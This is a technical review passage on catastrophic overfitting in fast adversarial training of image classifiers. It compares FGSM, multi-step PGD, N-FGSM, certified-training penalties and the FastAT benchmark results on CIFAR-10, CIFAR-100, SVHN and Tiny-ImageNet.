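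The timing of the reset matters because the average gradually absorbs the collapsed weights. In one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, and the network finished with 7.94%. When Pan reset the same run at a fixed epoch before the collapse, without a detector, it reached 49.99%. The benefit therefore comes from returning to weights that are still robust, and the detector only helps choose when to reset.

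For plain FGSM training, the resets gave 38.34%, about the same as selecting the best averaged checkpoint without them. Pan attributes this to the persistent bias, which shifts the average in the same direction as the weights, so each reset returns the network to a less robust point. Jia and colleagues had also found that ordinary weight averaging didn't prevent the collapse in random-start FGSM training, because the average included too many weights from after the collapse.

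## When multi-step training collapses too

Wang and colleagues prevented catastrophic overfitting at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 by adding just one attack step. But two-step training often fails at larger budgets and on other datasets, so a second gradient is not enough by itself. Training with many steps can also fail if the steps are long. These failures seem to depend more on how far the attack moves after each gradient than on how many gradients it computes.

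### Two-step training on SVHN and CIFAR-10

De Jorge and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, with three runs per setting. Their PGD-2 took steps of half the budget, and PGD-10 took steps of 2/255 at every budget. The table shows accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Budget | FGSM, random start | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 71.28% | 73.29% | 74.76% |
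| 6/255 | 0.11% | 60.53% | 63.90% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 20.68% ± 18.56 | 53.95% |
| 10/255 | 0.00% | 0.41% | 44.91% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.02% | 37.65% |

At 12/255, the PGD-2 network classified 94.16% of clean images correctly, compared with 80.08% for the PGD-10 network. Like a collapsed FGSM network, the PGD-2 network had high clean accuracy and almost no robustness.

The average of 20.68% at 8/255 comes from three runs with very different results. Given the spread of 18.56 points, one run must have finished at 45–47%, and neither of the others can have exceeded about 17%. PGD-2 training therefore sometimes works at this budget. Golgooni and colleagues reported 47.28% for the same budget and dataset, but they tested the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images, so their result would not show a later collapse.

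PGD-2 training can fail on CIFAR-10 as well as SVHN. In CIFAR-10 experiments by de Jorge and colleagues, its robust accuracy was 38.13% at 12/255, 22.89% ± 15.26 at 14/255 and 9.60% ± 13.37 at 16/255. We would expect these spreads if one run in three collapsed at 14/255 and two in three at 16/255. CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern at the same budgets, and PGD-10 training stayed stable throughout. Lin and colleagues reprint the SVHN figures for 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255 but ran their own CIFAR-10 experiments, with more stable results. Their PGD-2 training finished with 24.32% robust accuracy at 16/255 and 11.24% at 32/255, with little variation between runs.

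On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's PGD-2 runs at 16/255 were also unstable, and Golgooni and colleagues report that PGD-2 training at this budget sometimes ends with poor robust accuracy. When they combined PGD-2 with ZeroGrad, their method of ignoring the smallest gradient components, the problem disappeared and robust accuracy reached about 28%.

Lin and colleagues probably used a weaker PGD-2 attack than de Jorge and colleagues did. They don't state their step size, but shorter steps would weaken the attack, and training on weaker examples usually raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy. At 8/255, their PGD-2 network had higher clean accuracy than that of de Jorge and colleagues (85.07% against 81.41%) and lower robust accuracy (45.27% against 49.58%), and the same was true at 12/255. A general difference in training is less likely, because the two groups' PGD-10 results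 at these budgets agree to within about 1.4 points.

Their stable result at 32/255 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the network had little robustness to lose at that budget. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy from 11.24% to 3.77%, and guessing would give 10%.

De Jorge and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger network. PGD-2 training again failed at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, this time in every run, but on SVHN it kept 26.8% robust accuracy at 12/255. The SVHN result is doubtful because the table may contain copying errors. Several of the multi-step figures for the larger network match those for the smaller one to two decimal places, including the PGD-10 results at 8/255. If the SVHN result is correct, it suggests that a larger network can prevent the collapse.

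### The same limit for one step and two

PGD-2 differs from FGSM in the number of steps and their length. De Jorge and colleagues' results for the 18-layer network let us compare the two at equal step lengths. A PGD-2 attack with a budget of 12/255 takes steps of 6/255, the same length as FGSM's single step with a budget of 6/255. In the table below, a step length counts as failing if at least one run appears to have collapsed.

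| Dataset | FGSM, longest safe step | FGSM, shortest failing step | PGD-2, longest safe step | PGD-2, shortest failing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 6/255 | 7/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 6/255 | 7/255 |
| SVHN | 2/255 | 4/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, one-step training (FGSM) and two-step training (PGD-2) fail at about the same step length. On CIFAR-100, PGD-2 tolerates slightly longer steps. So PGD-2 works at roughly twice the budget of FGSM mainly because each of its steps is half as long at a given budget.

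The comparison puts PGD-2 at somewhat of a disadvantage because its budget is twice as large at the same step length. If a larger budget makes the loss more curved, the second gradient may still be helping by offsetting the harder task. However, single-step experiments suggest that the budget matters less than the step length. With random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw a collapse once the step exceeded 8/255, whether the budget was 8/255 or 16/255.

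Their runs lasted 200 epochs, and shorter training seems to allow longer steps. Wong and colleagues put the step-size limit at about 11/255 for a budget of 8/255. For a budget of 16/255, Golgooni and colleagues found that a step of 12/255 worked but 14/255 did not. In these experiments, too, doubling the budget barely changed the limit.

A single short step limits how far training can move each pixel value, and the run with a step of 12/255 finished with only 16.73% robust accuracy at 16/255, about half of what PGD-10 training achieves. Extra steps solve this problem, since ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by up to 20/255. But the success of PGD-10 in these experiments doesn't show what the number of steps contributes by itself, because its steps of 2/255 were short enough that even FGSM could use them without catastrophic overfitting on all three datasets.

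It is less clear why SVHN requires shorter steps. Golgooni and colleagues suggest that much of each image is background with very small gradients. These would make sign steps less accurate, so the steps would have to be shorter. Huang and colleagues found that training on images with large gradients collapses at shorter step lengths. This shows that the limit depends on the data, but they compared groups of images within CIFAR-10 rather than different datasets.

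### Many long steps

He and colleagues varied the number and length of the steps separately. They trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 16/255 and recorded the lowest PGD-10 accuracy in the second half of each run, so a temporary collapse counts as much as a permanent one.

For a given number of steps, robust accuracy first rose as longer steps strengthened the attack. Accuracy fell as step length increased further, first from robust overfitting and then from catastrophic overfitting. At step lengths of 12/255 or more, adding steps did not prevent catastrophic overfitting.

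Adding iterations doesn't make each step smaller. If the gradient for a pixel value keeps changing sign, the value moves by as much as 12/255 each time, so the attack can't settle near a narrow peak in the loss. A step of 12/255 is three quarters of this budget, the same fraction that made the attack jump back and forth in the earlier one-dimensional example.

The exact limit may not carry over to ordinary training. For their FGSM runs, He and colleagues turned off weight decay, which normally pulls all weights slightly towards zero, to reproduce the collapse reliably. They describe the PGD settings as almost the same. With weight decay, training might tolerate longer steps. The experiment still shows that using many steps doesn't guarantee stability.

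### Seven PGD steps followed by a full step

He and colleagues also tested whether a good starting point protects single-step training. At 16/255, they used a seven-step PGD attack to find a harmful perturbation δ₇, then took one more step of the full budget from there. Leaving any clipping aside, the training perturbation was

$$\delta = \delta_7 + \varepsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta_7),y)\big)$$

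The network collapsed even though the attack computed eight gradients per image, more than the standard PGD-7 attack does. Training was less stable than with a random start. Robustness sometimes returned, but the network collapsed again after enough training.

The earlier steps of any PGD attack determine where the last step starts, but the attack computes its last gradient before taking that step, so it can't correct an overshoot. This hardly matters in ordinary PGD-10 training, because the last step is short, but here that step could move every pixel value by 16/255.

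A full final step does little harm while the loss is nearly linear. By then, PGD has pushed most pixel values to the edge of the allowed range, and the last gradient points the same way, so clipping keeps them there. Once the loss curves, some gradient components change sign near the peak. If this happens for a pixel value at the upper edge, the final step moves it all the way back to its original value, which can undo much of what the first seven steps achieved. A strong starting point may make a long last step riskier, since the loss can fall much further from there than it can rise.

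This result limits Jia and colleagues' idea that PGD-2 is simply FGSM with a better starting point. Their stored starting points prevented collapse at 8/255, but a good starting point was not enough to prevent it in He and colleagues' experiments at 16/255, where the final step was twice as long.

"Free" adversarial training repeats full-size steps on the same batch but updates the weights after each one, which makes it harder to compare with PGD. In the CIFAR-10 runs of de Jorge and colleagues, it was unstable at 12/255 and finished with no robust accuracy at 14/255, despite computing several gradients per batch.

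The opposite experiment would show whether the last step matters more than the others. An attack could begin with several steps of 16/255 and finish with a few of 2/255. If training stayed stable, long steps would be harmful mainly when no shorter steps follow to correct them. If it collapsed, long steps would be harmful wherever they occur in the attack.

### One-step DeepFool

FGSM moves every image by the same amount, so we might suspect that the fixed length of its step causes the collapse. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested a one-step attack that chooses a different length for each image. DeepFool treats the network's output scores as linear and estimates the smallest change that would alter its answer. If the network currently gives its highest score *f_c* to class *c*, the step towards another class *k* has the length

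$$r_k = \frac{f_c-f_k}{\|\nabla_x f_c-\nabla_x f_k\|_1}$$

The attack picks the class that requires the shortest step and goes 2% further. For example, if the scores differ by 1 and the denominator is 40, the step length is 0.025, or about 6/255. If the denominator rises to 160 with the same score gap, the length falls to about 1.6/255.

They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with this attack for 200 epochs. At a budget of 6/255, training was stable. At 8/255, PGD-10 accuracy began to fall at epoch 36 and was near zero by about epoch 65, while accuracy under the training attack rose. FGSM training usually collapses much faster, in an epoch or less.

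After an FGSM collapse, perturbations of 20% of the full length fooled the network more often than full-length ones. After the DeepFool collapse, longer perturbations were still more effective than shorter ones in the same direction, but the attack now produced much shorter perturbations. The network's gradients had also grown, and its decision boundary had moved closer to the images.

The formula suggests why the attack weakened. A steep gradient at the image makes the boundary appear close, so the attack stops early. If the scores then level off, the attack has stopped short of the boundary. One-step DeepFool apparently fails because it doesn't move the image far enough, whereas FGSM can fail by moving it too far. Both attacks use the gradient at one point to predict the network's behaviour elsewhere, without checking the prediction.

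### Testing the five explanations

The local linearity explanation accounts for most of these failures. Under it, a step is guaranteed to raise the loss if ‖g‖₁ > βdα/2. This condition depends on the step length α but not on the budget or the number of steps, so the explanation fits the similar limits for FGSM and PGD-2, the failure of many long steps, and the collapse after a PGD-7 start. It doesn't predict the limit for a given dataset without measurements of the gradient and curvature during training. The DeepFool case requires a broader version of the explanation, in which relying on a single gradient can make an attack stop too early as well as overshoot.

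**Training inside the perturbation range.** This explanation accounts for the collapses least well. PGD-2's step size grows in proportion to the budget, so as long as the gradient signs stay the same, its examples cover the same share of the range at 16/255 as at 8/255. Coverage alone therefore cannot explain why training is stable at one budget and collapses at the other. DeepFool also trains on perturbations of many lengths, yet it collapses without showing the distorted boundary that Kim and colleagues described.

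A further problem is that boundary distortion was a late consequence of the collapse in an FGSM run that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli recorded batch by batch. They resumed training at epoch 12 and saw PGD-10 accuracy fall to zero between batches 140 and 392. During that time, FGSM perturbations of every length they tested lost their effect. Short perturbations began to fool the network more often than long ones only after batch 392, when robustness was already gone.

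**Abnormal examples.** Long steps are more likely to lower the loss, so the account of Lin and colleagues fits the failures of PGD-2 and of many-step training with long steps. It fits the PGD-7 experiment especially well, because a full step from a point of high loss should produce many abnormal examples. But none of these papers counts them in the multi-step runs that collapsed. DeepFool is probably a case of collapse that didn't require them. Its longer perturbations fooled the model on more images than its shorter ones, which suggests that the attack usually raised the loss, but by too little. Accuracy is an imperfect guide to loss, so a direct count of abnormal examples could change this conclusion.

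He and colleagues see their multi-step failures as support for the idea that the network learns to read the label from the perturbation, since a long final step could add enough information about the label. But the size of the finished perturbation can't explain the failures. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Golgooni and colleagues measured an average change per pixel value of 6.67/255 for PGD-2 and 7.16/255 for PGD-10 late in training. PGD-10's larger changes should be easier to read, yet PGD-10 is more stable. The explanation therefore has to rely on PGD-10's shorter steps, which keep the attack away from perturbations that help the network.

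DeepFool fits this explanation less well because it moves an image away from the class the network currently predicts, without using the correct label. Its perturbation can therefore reveal the label only when the prediction is already right. The shrinking perturbations offer a simpler explanation for the high accuracy under the training attack. Running the random-label test on the collapsed multi-step networks would show whether they had learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

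**Weight drift.** On Pan's account, multi-step training should collapse whenever its own attack fails to detect the loss of robustness. This fits every failure described here but doesn't predict which attacks will fail. Two long steps could miss the drift, just as three short ones did in Pan's test of an FGSM-trained network. Testing the account would require measuring the PGD-2 and PGD-10 losses along the path to a collapsed PGD-2 network. The PGD-2 loss should stay nearly flat while the PGD-10 loss rises.

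He and colleagues also turned off weight decay, which could fit the drift explanation and the attack-accuracy explanation equally well. Where the training loss is flat, weight decay may be one of the few things still limiting how far the weights move, so removing it should make drift easier. Removing it could also let the weights grow until the loss becomes too curved for long steps.

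## Single-step methods that avoid the collapse

Training can avoid catastrophic overfitting with only one attack gradient per image. Several single-step methods stay robust on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and a few do so at budgets where PGD-2 training collapses. These methods use noise, a few multi-step examples, better starting points, or limits on how strongly the network can respond to any small change.

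### Strong noise without clipping

De Jorge and colleagues changed random-start FGSM in two ways. Their method, N-FGSM, adds stronger noise before the attack step and doesn't clip the result afterwards:

$$\delta=\eta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta),y)\big),\qquad \eta_i\sim\text{Uniform}[-k,k]$$

By default, *k* is 2ε and α is ε, so a pixel value can move by up to 3ε from its original value. The researchers treat the noise as data augmentation, like random cropping, instead of as part of the attack, so the attack gets its full budget around the noisy image.

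Clipping would halve the distance that the attack step moves a pixel value, averaged over all starting points. Suppose the step raises the value. A quarter of the time, the noise has already put it more than ε above the original, so clipping returns it to +ε with or without the step. In tests at 8/255, clipping lowered robust accuracy, and the drop was larger with more noise.

The step size also has to suit the amount of noise. At ε = 8/255 with noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, but a step of 1.5ε led to a collapse. Training with noise but no attack step gave little robustness against large perturbations.

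De Jorge and colleagues measured the following accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Budget | FGSM | GradAlign | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 65.99% | 65.65% | 66.06% |
| 8/255 | 0.00% | 44.11% | 44.36% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 28.66% | 30.45% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 18.40% | 19.00% |

N-FGSM takes no more compute than FGSM and about a third as much as GradAlign. In the same set of experiments, PGD-2 training became unstable at 14/255 and 16/255. At these budgets, a second gradient is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to avoid the collapse.

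The default settings don't work everywhere. On SVHN at 12/255, the researchers raised the noise to 3ε. A larger network needed noise of 4ε on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and shorter steps on SVHN at 10/255 and 12/255. On ImageNet at 6/255, N-FGSM reached 17.12%, random-start FGSM 16.49% and plain FGSM 0.08%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found plain FGSM ahead of random-start FGSM, and the disagreement between the two results supports their suspicion that bad luck played a part in their runs.

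At larger budgets the results conflict. De Jorge and colleagues report that N-FGSM does not collapse at 20/255 or 24/255, with 20.62% and 15.3% accuracy under PGD. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of 18-layer network for 30 epochs and found that N-FGSM collapsed at both budgets. In a seven-layer network trained for 160 epochs, N-FGSM was already unstable at 16/255. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 7.13% over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±11.43 points, which would fit two runs at around 17% and three near zero. At 24/255, the average was 0.23%. A five-layer network trained on the shorter schedule did not collapse at 24/255. Strong noise seems to raise the budget at which training fails, by an amount that depends on the network and the schedule.

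### Longer perturbations, yet no collapse

N-FGSM avoids the collapse even though its perturbation at 8/255 is as long as a plain FGSM step of 12.2/255. This is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's argument that a random start helps only by shortening the perturbation.

The length of the perturbation doesn't explain why N-FGSM is stable, whether we measure it from the unaltered image or from the noisy starting point where the attack computes its gradient. From the noisy point, N-FGSM moves every pixel value by exactly ε, just as plain FGSM does from the unaltered image, and plain FGSM collapses at 8/255. Greater length alone doesn't help either, since random-start FGSM trained at 12/255 had no robustness when de Jorge and colleagues tested it at 8/255.

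A better explanation is that noise smooths the loss. For small noise and a smooth loss, the average loss on noisy images is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\,L(x+\eta)\;\approx\;L(x)+\frac{k^2}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, the cross-entropy loss is a convex function of the image, so the sum can't be negative. It is large where the network's outputs respond sharply to small changes in the image, and training on noisy images penalises this sensitivity. Doubling *k* makes the penalty four times as strong. The formula is only a guide, because noise of 16/255 often crosses from one piece to another. Still, de Jorge and colleagues found that the loss around N-FGSM's images had no distorted peak at the end of training and looked much like the loss after GradAlign.

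This account fits the local linearity explanation and changes only the reason why noise helps.

Noise might also make it harder for the network to extract the label from the perturbation, but this is unlikely to be the main reason. With the default settings, a quarter of the pixel values are perturbed in the direction opposite to the gradient's sign, whereas none are with random-start FGSM and the recommended step. The other three quarters of the 3,072 signs would still be correct, which is plenty for a network to extract the label from.

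### A small dose of multi-step examples

Xie and colleagues keep FGSM training but add a penalty that ties the network's outputs on FGSM examples to its outputs on PGD examples:

$$\lambda\,\big\|f_\theta(x_{\text{FGSM}})-f_\theta(x_{\text{PGD}})\big\|_2$$

The method builds on the observation that the distance between these outputs stays small in healthy training and jumps when FGSM training collapses. Computing the penalty on just one image per batch, with three PGD steps, saves time. After 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network had 47.19% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 47.99% for PGD-7 training and zero for FGSM. Training took 212 minutes, compared with 493 for PGD-7 and 119 for FGSM.

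Surprisingly, one image per batch is enough. If PGD training worked mainly by supplying better examples for every image, we'd expect using it on so few images to do little. The result fits better with the weight-drift explanation, in which the training loss only needs some term that rises when the network starts to lose its robustness to PGD. Xie and colleagues tested their networks with PGD and with a PGD attack on a different loss, both weaker tests than AutoAttack.

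Wang and colleagues instead change the type of example each epoch, rotating through unattacked images, random-start FGSM examples and multi-step examples. Each unattacked image is a blend of two photographs, with their labels blended too. With two-step attacks in the multi-step epochs, the method computes an average of (1 + 2 + 3)/3 = 2 gradients per batch, the same as FGSM training. A variant uses more attack steps as training goes on. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 after 60 epochs.

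| Training method | Gradients per batch | AutoAttack accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 0.00% | 121 |
| Rotation, two steps | 2 | 41.36% | 123 |
| Rotation, one to three steps | 2 | 42.37% | 123 |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 41.87% | 179 |
| Rotation, two to eight steps | 3 | 45.68% | 183 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 46.88% | 464 |

These scores are harder to interpret because the rotation always ends with a multi-step epoch. Li and colleagues found that a few batches of PGD training can restore a collapsed network, so this method may repair collapses as well as prevent them. Measuring accuracy at the end of each single-step epoch would distinguish repair from prevention.

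### Starts from earlier perturbations

Jia and colleagues store each image's perturbation and use it as the starting point in a later epoch, according to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025). Successive epochs then act a little like steps of one long attack, except that the weights change between them. If this is what protects the network, PGD's advantage comes partly from the starting point of its last step.

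The evidence that a better starting point prevents the collapse is mixed. FGSM-PGI, which uses such a start, also penalises the distance between the network's outputs at the starting point and at the finished example, so its success can't be attributed to the start alone. Training also collapsed when He and colleagues used a seven-step PGD start, which suggests that a good start isn't enough when the final step is long.

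Storing a perturbation for every image also takes memory. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, against 4.6 GB for FGSM. A related method, FGSM-UAP, keeps only a few universal perturbations, each of which works on many images. It needed about 4.6 GB, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was within 0.7 points of FGSM-PGI's on all three datasets.

### Certified training

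Certified training computes an upper bound on the loss that any perturbation within the budget could cause, and trains the network to lower that bound, whereas an attack can only show that some perturbation is harmful.

The cheapest way to compute it is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes the whole perturbation box through the network as a range of values for each unit. If a unit computes 2*a* − 3*b*, and *a* and *b* can each vary by ±0.1, its output can vary by at most ±(0.2 + 0.3) = ±0.5. Repeating this through all the layers gives a range for each output score and, from these, an upper bound on the loss:

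$$L_{\text{attack}}\;\le\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\;\le\;L_{\text{IBP}}$$

A failed attack lowers the left side without making the network safer, but it has no effect on the right side. Training on L_IBP alone therefore can't suffer catastrophic overfitting. But the ranges treat each unit's inputs as if they varied independently, so the bound can be extremely loose in deep networks. De Palma and colleagues found that the IBP loss of an untrained 18-layer network was more than ten billion times larger than that of their five- and seven-layer networks.

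They therefore combined the two losses, training on single-step examples while keeping the IBP loss low. They also designed ForwAbs, a penalty that takes less compute. It replaces every weight with its absolute value and propagates the width of the box through the network in a single pass. With FGSM examples, all the versions they tried could prevent the collapse on CIFAR-10, at 8/255 and at 24/255, where plain FGSM had lost all its robustness by epoch 3.

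The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the seven-layer network trained for 160 epochs. ForwAbs used N-FGSM examples in these runs.

| Training method | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% |
| IBP loss only | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% |

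At 24/255, training without any attack produced a more robust model than PGD-10 training. At 16/255, the difference was within the confidence intervals. This success was limited to CIFAR-10, and the training greatly reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, IBP training reached 3.78%, compared with 6.15% for PGD-10 training. On SVHN, one of the combined losses caused a collapse at 12/255, where N-FGSM alone was stable.

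### The FastAT benchmark

Published scores are hard to compare because they come from different networks, schedules and attacks. Pan and Yao therefore reimplemented 19 fast methods and ordinary PGD training in one codebase. They trained each method three times for 100 epochs at 8/255, without extra data, and used the same network and optimiser settings for all methods on a given dataset. The fast methods all used label smoothing and weight averaging, while PGD training was included with and without averaging.

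The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for selected methods, including Pan's newer method, which combines weight resets with a penalty on output differences.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| PGD, no averaging | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
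| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |

LIET, from *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, is designed to remove label information during training. NuAT penalises output differences across a whole batch. It worked well on CIFAR-10 but badly on the harder datasets.

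Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends heavily on whether PGD uses averaging. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods scored higher than PGD without averaging, but none scored higher than PGD with it. The second comparison is fairer because the fast methods also use averaging. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET was ahead of averaged PGD by only 0.11 points, less than the spread between runs. Pan's newer method has a clearer lead on the two harder datasets, and on CIFAR-100 it needs roughly half the computation of PGD training.

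### What the best checkpoint hides

The benchmark's training curves reveal many collapses that are not obvious in its accuracy tables. Pan found 11 collapsed runs on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100. Each method was run three times, so the 11 CIFAR-10 collapses must come from at least four methods. If none of the 11 were PGD runs, nearly a fifth of the 19 fast methods' 57 CIFAR-10 runs collapsed.

These runs can still have respectable scores because the checkpoint that Pan and Yao test may come from before the collapse. Plain FGSM collapsed by epoch 21 in Pan's reruns, so a checkpoint from before then has had only about a fifth of the 100 epochs of training. Weight averaging gives further protection. In 7 of the 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs, the averaged weights stayed robust until the end of training, and in the other 4 they collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later than the current weights.

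The choice of checkpoint explains most of the disagreement about plain FGSM on CIFAR-10. Pan and Yao report 37.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, while Wang and colleagues, who evidently tested networks from the end of training, measured 0.01% or less. Both results are useful, but only the result from Wang and colleagues shows whether training stayed stable.

Choosing the best checkpoint is reasonable in practice. It requires a multi-step attack on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch, which adds only about a tenth to the number of gradients computed in FGSM training. But it can choose a network that looks robust under PGD-10 but isn't. The penalty method ELLE averaged 32.46% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a spread of 25.27 points over three runs, so two runs must have scored around 47% and the third around 3%. By the same arithmetic, the failed run probably still scored about 47% under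 PGD-10, so the selection rule would not have rejected it.

### What the stable methods share with PGD training

The successful methods differ in their examples, starting points and penalties, but they all seem to keep the network smooth enough around each input for one gradient to remain informative. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss gradients grew by several orders of magnitude in collapsed FGSM networks but stayed small throughout N-FGSM and PGD-10 training. With the latter two methods, the perturbations for a given image also stayed recognisably similar from early to late training. De Palma and colleagues found that the IBP loss fell as the number of attack steps in training rose, so PGD-trained networks have smaller output ranges although their training doesn't target this.

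These measurements alone are weak evidence about causes, because any network that hasn't collapsed would probably look similar. The interventions are more informative. ForwAbs, which depends only on the weights and the budget, prevented the collapse while the attack remained a single full FGSM step. The network therefore didn't need training examples from inside the perturbation range, which counts against the coverage explanation. It also didn't need a multi-step loss to detect drift in its weights, although Xie and colleagues' results suggest that such a loss can help.

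This favours the local linearity explanation. However, a network that responds less to every small change is also less able to infer a label from its own perturbation, so ForwAbs doesn't distinguish the first explanation from the fourth.

Another property that the stable methods may share is variety in their perturbations. De Jorge and colleagues measured this by counting the independent directions needed to describe most of the variation in an image's perturbations over several epochs. Before any collapse, the number was higher for PGD-10 than for FGSM, and highest for N-FGSM. But after FGSM collapsed, its perturbations became more varied than those of PGD-10 and N-FGSM, so variety alone doesn't keep a network robust.

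### More steps still add robustness

Extra steps can prevent the collapse, and they can also make a stable network more robust. In Wang and colleagues' runs, neither PGD-2 nor PGD-7 collapsed, but PGD-7 scored five points higher under AutoAttack because its additional steps found stronger adversarial examples.

Single-step methods can avoid catastrophic overfitting and still be less robust than multi-step training. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, N-FGSM reached 48.12% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 51.33% for PGD-10 training. De Jorge and colleagues found that this gap grew with the budget. They suggest that a larger budget allows many more possible perturbations, which an attack with more steps can search more thoroughly.

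The best methods in the benchmark have nearly closed this gap at 8/255, but they do so partly by changing the training loss. FGSM-PGI, NuAT and Pan's method all penalise changes in the network's outputs. You and Lee show why this can help, using the fact that cross-entropy is convex in the output scores *f*:

$$L(f(x+\delta))\le L(f(x))+\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)\cdot\nabla_f L(f(x))+\tfrac14\big\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big\|_2^2$$

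If the outputs barely change, the loss on the attacked image can't be much higher than on the original. This bound covers only the perturbation the attack found, so it offers no guarantee once that attack stops working.

The benchmark's PGD runs don't include these penalties. To measure what extra steps still contribute, researchers would have to train networks with PGD at several budgets, using the same penalties and weight averaging as the best single-step methods, and compare both the final networks and the best checkpoints.
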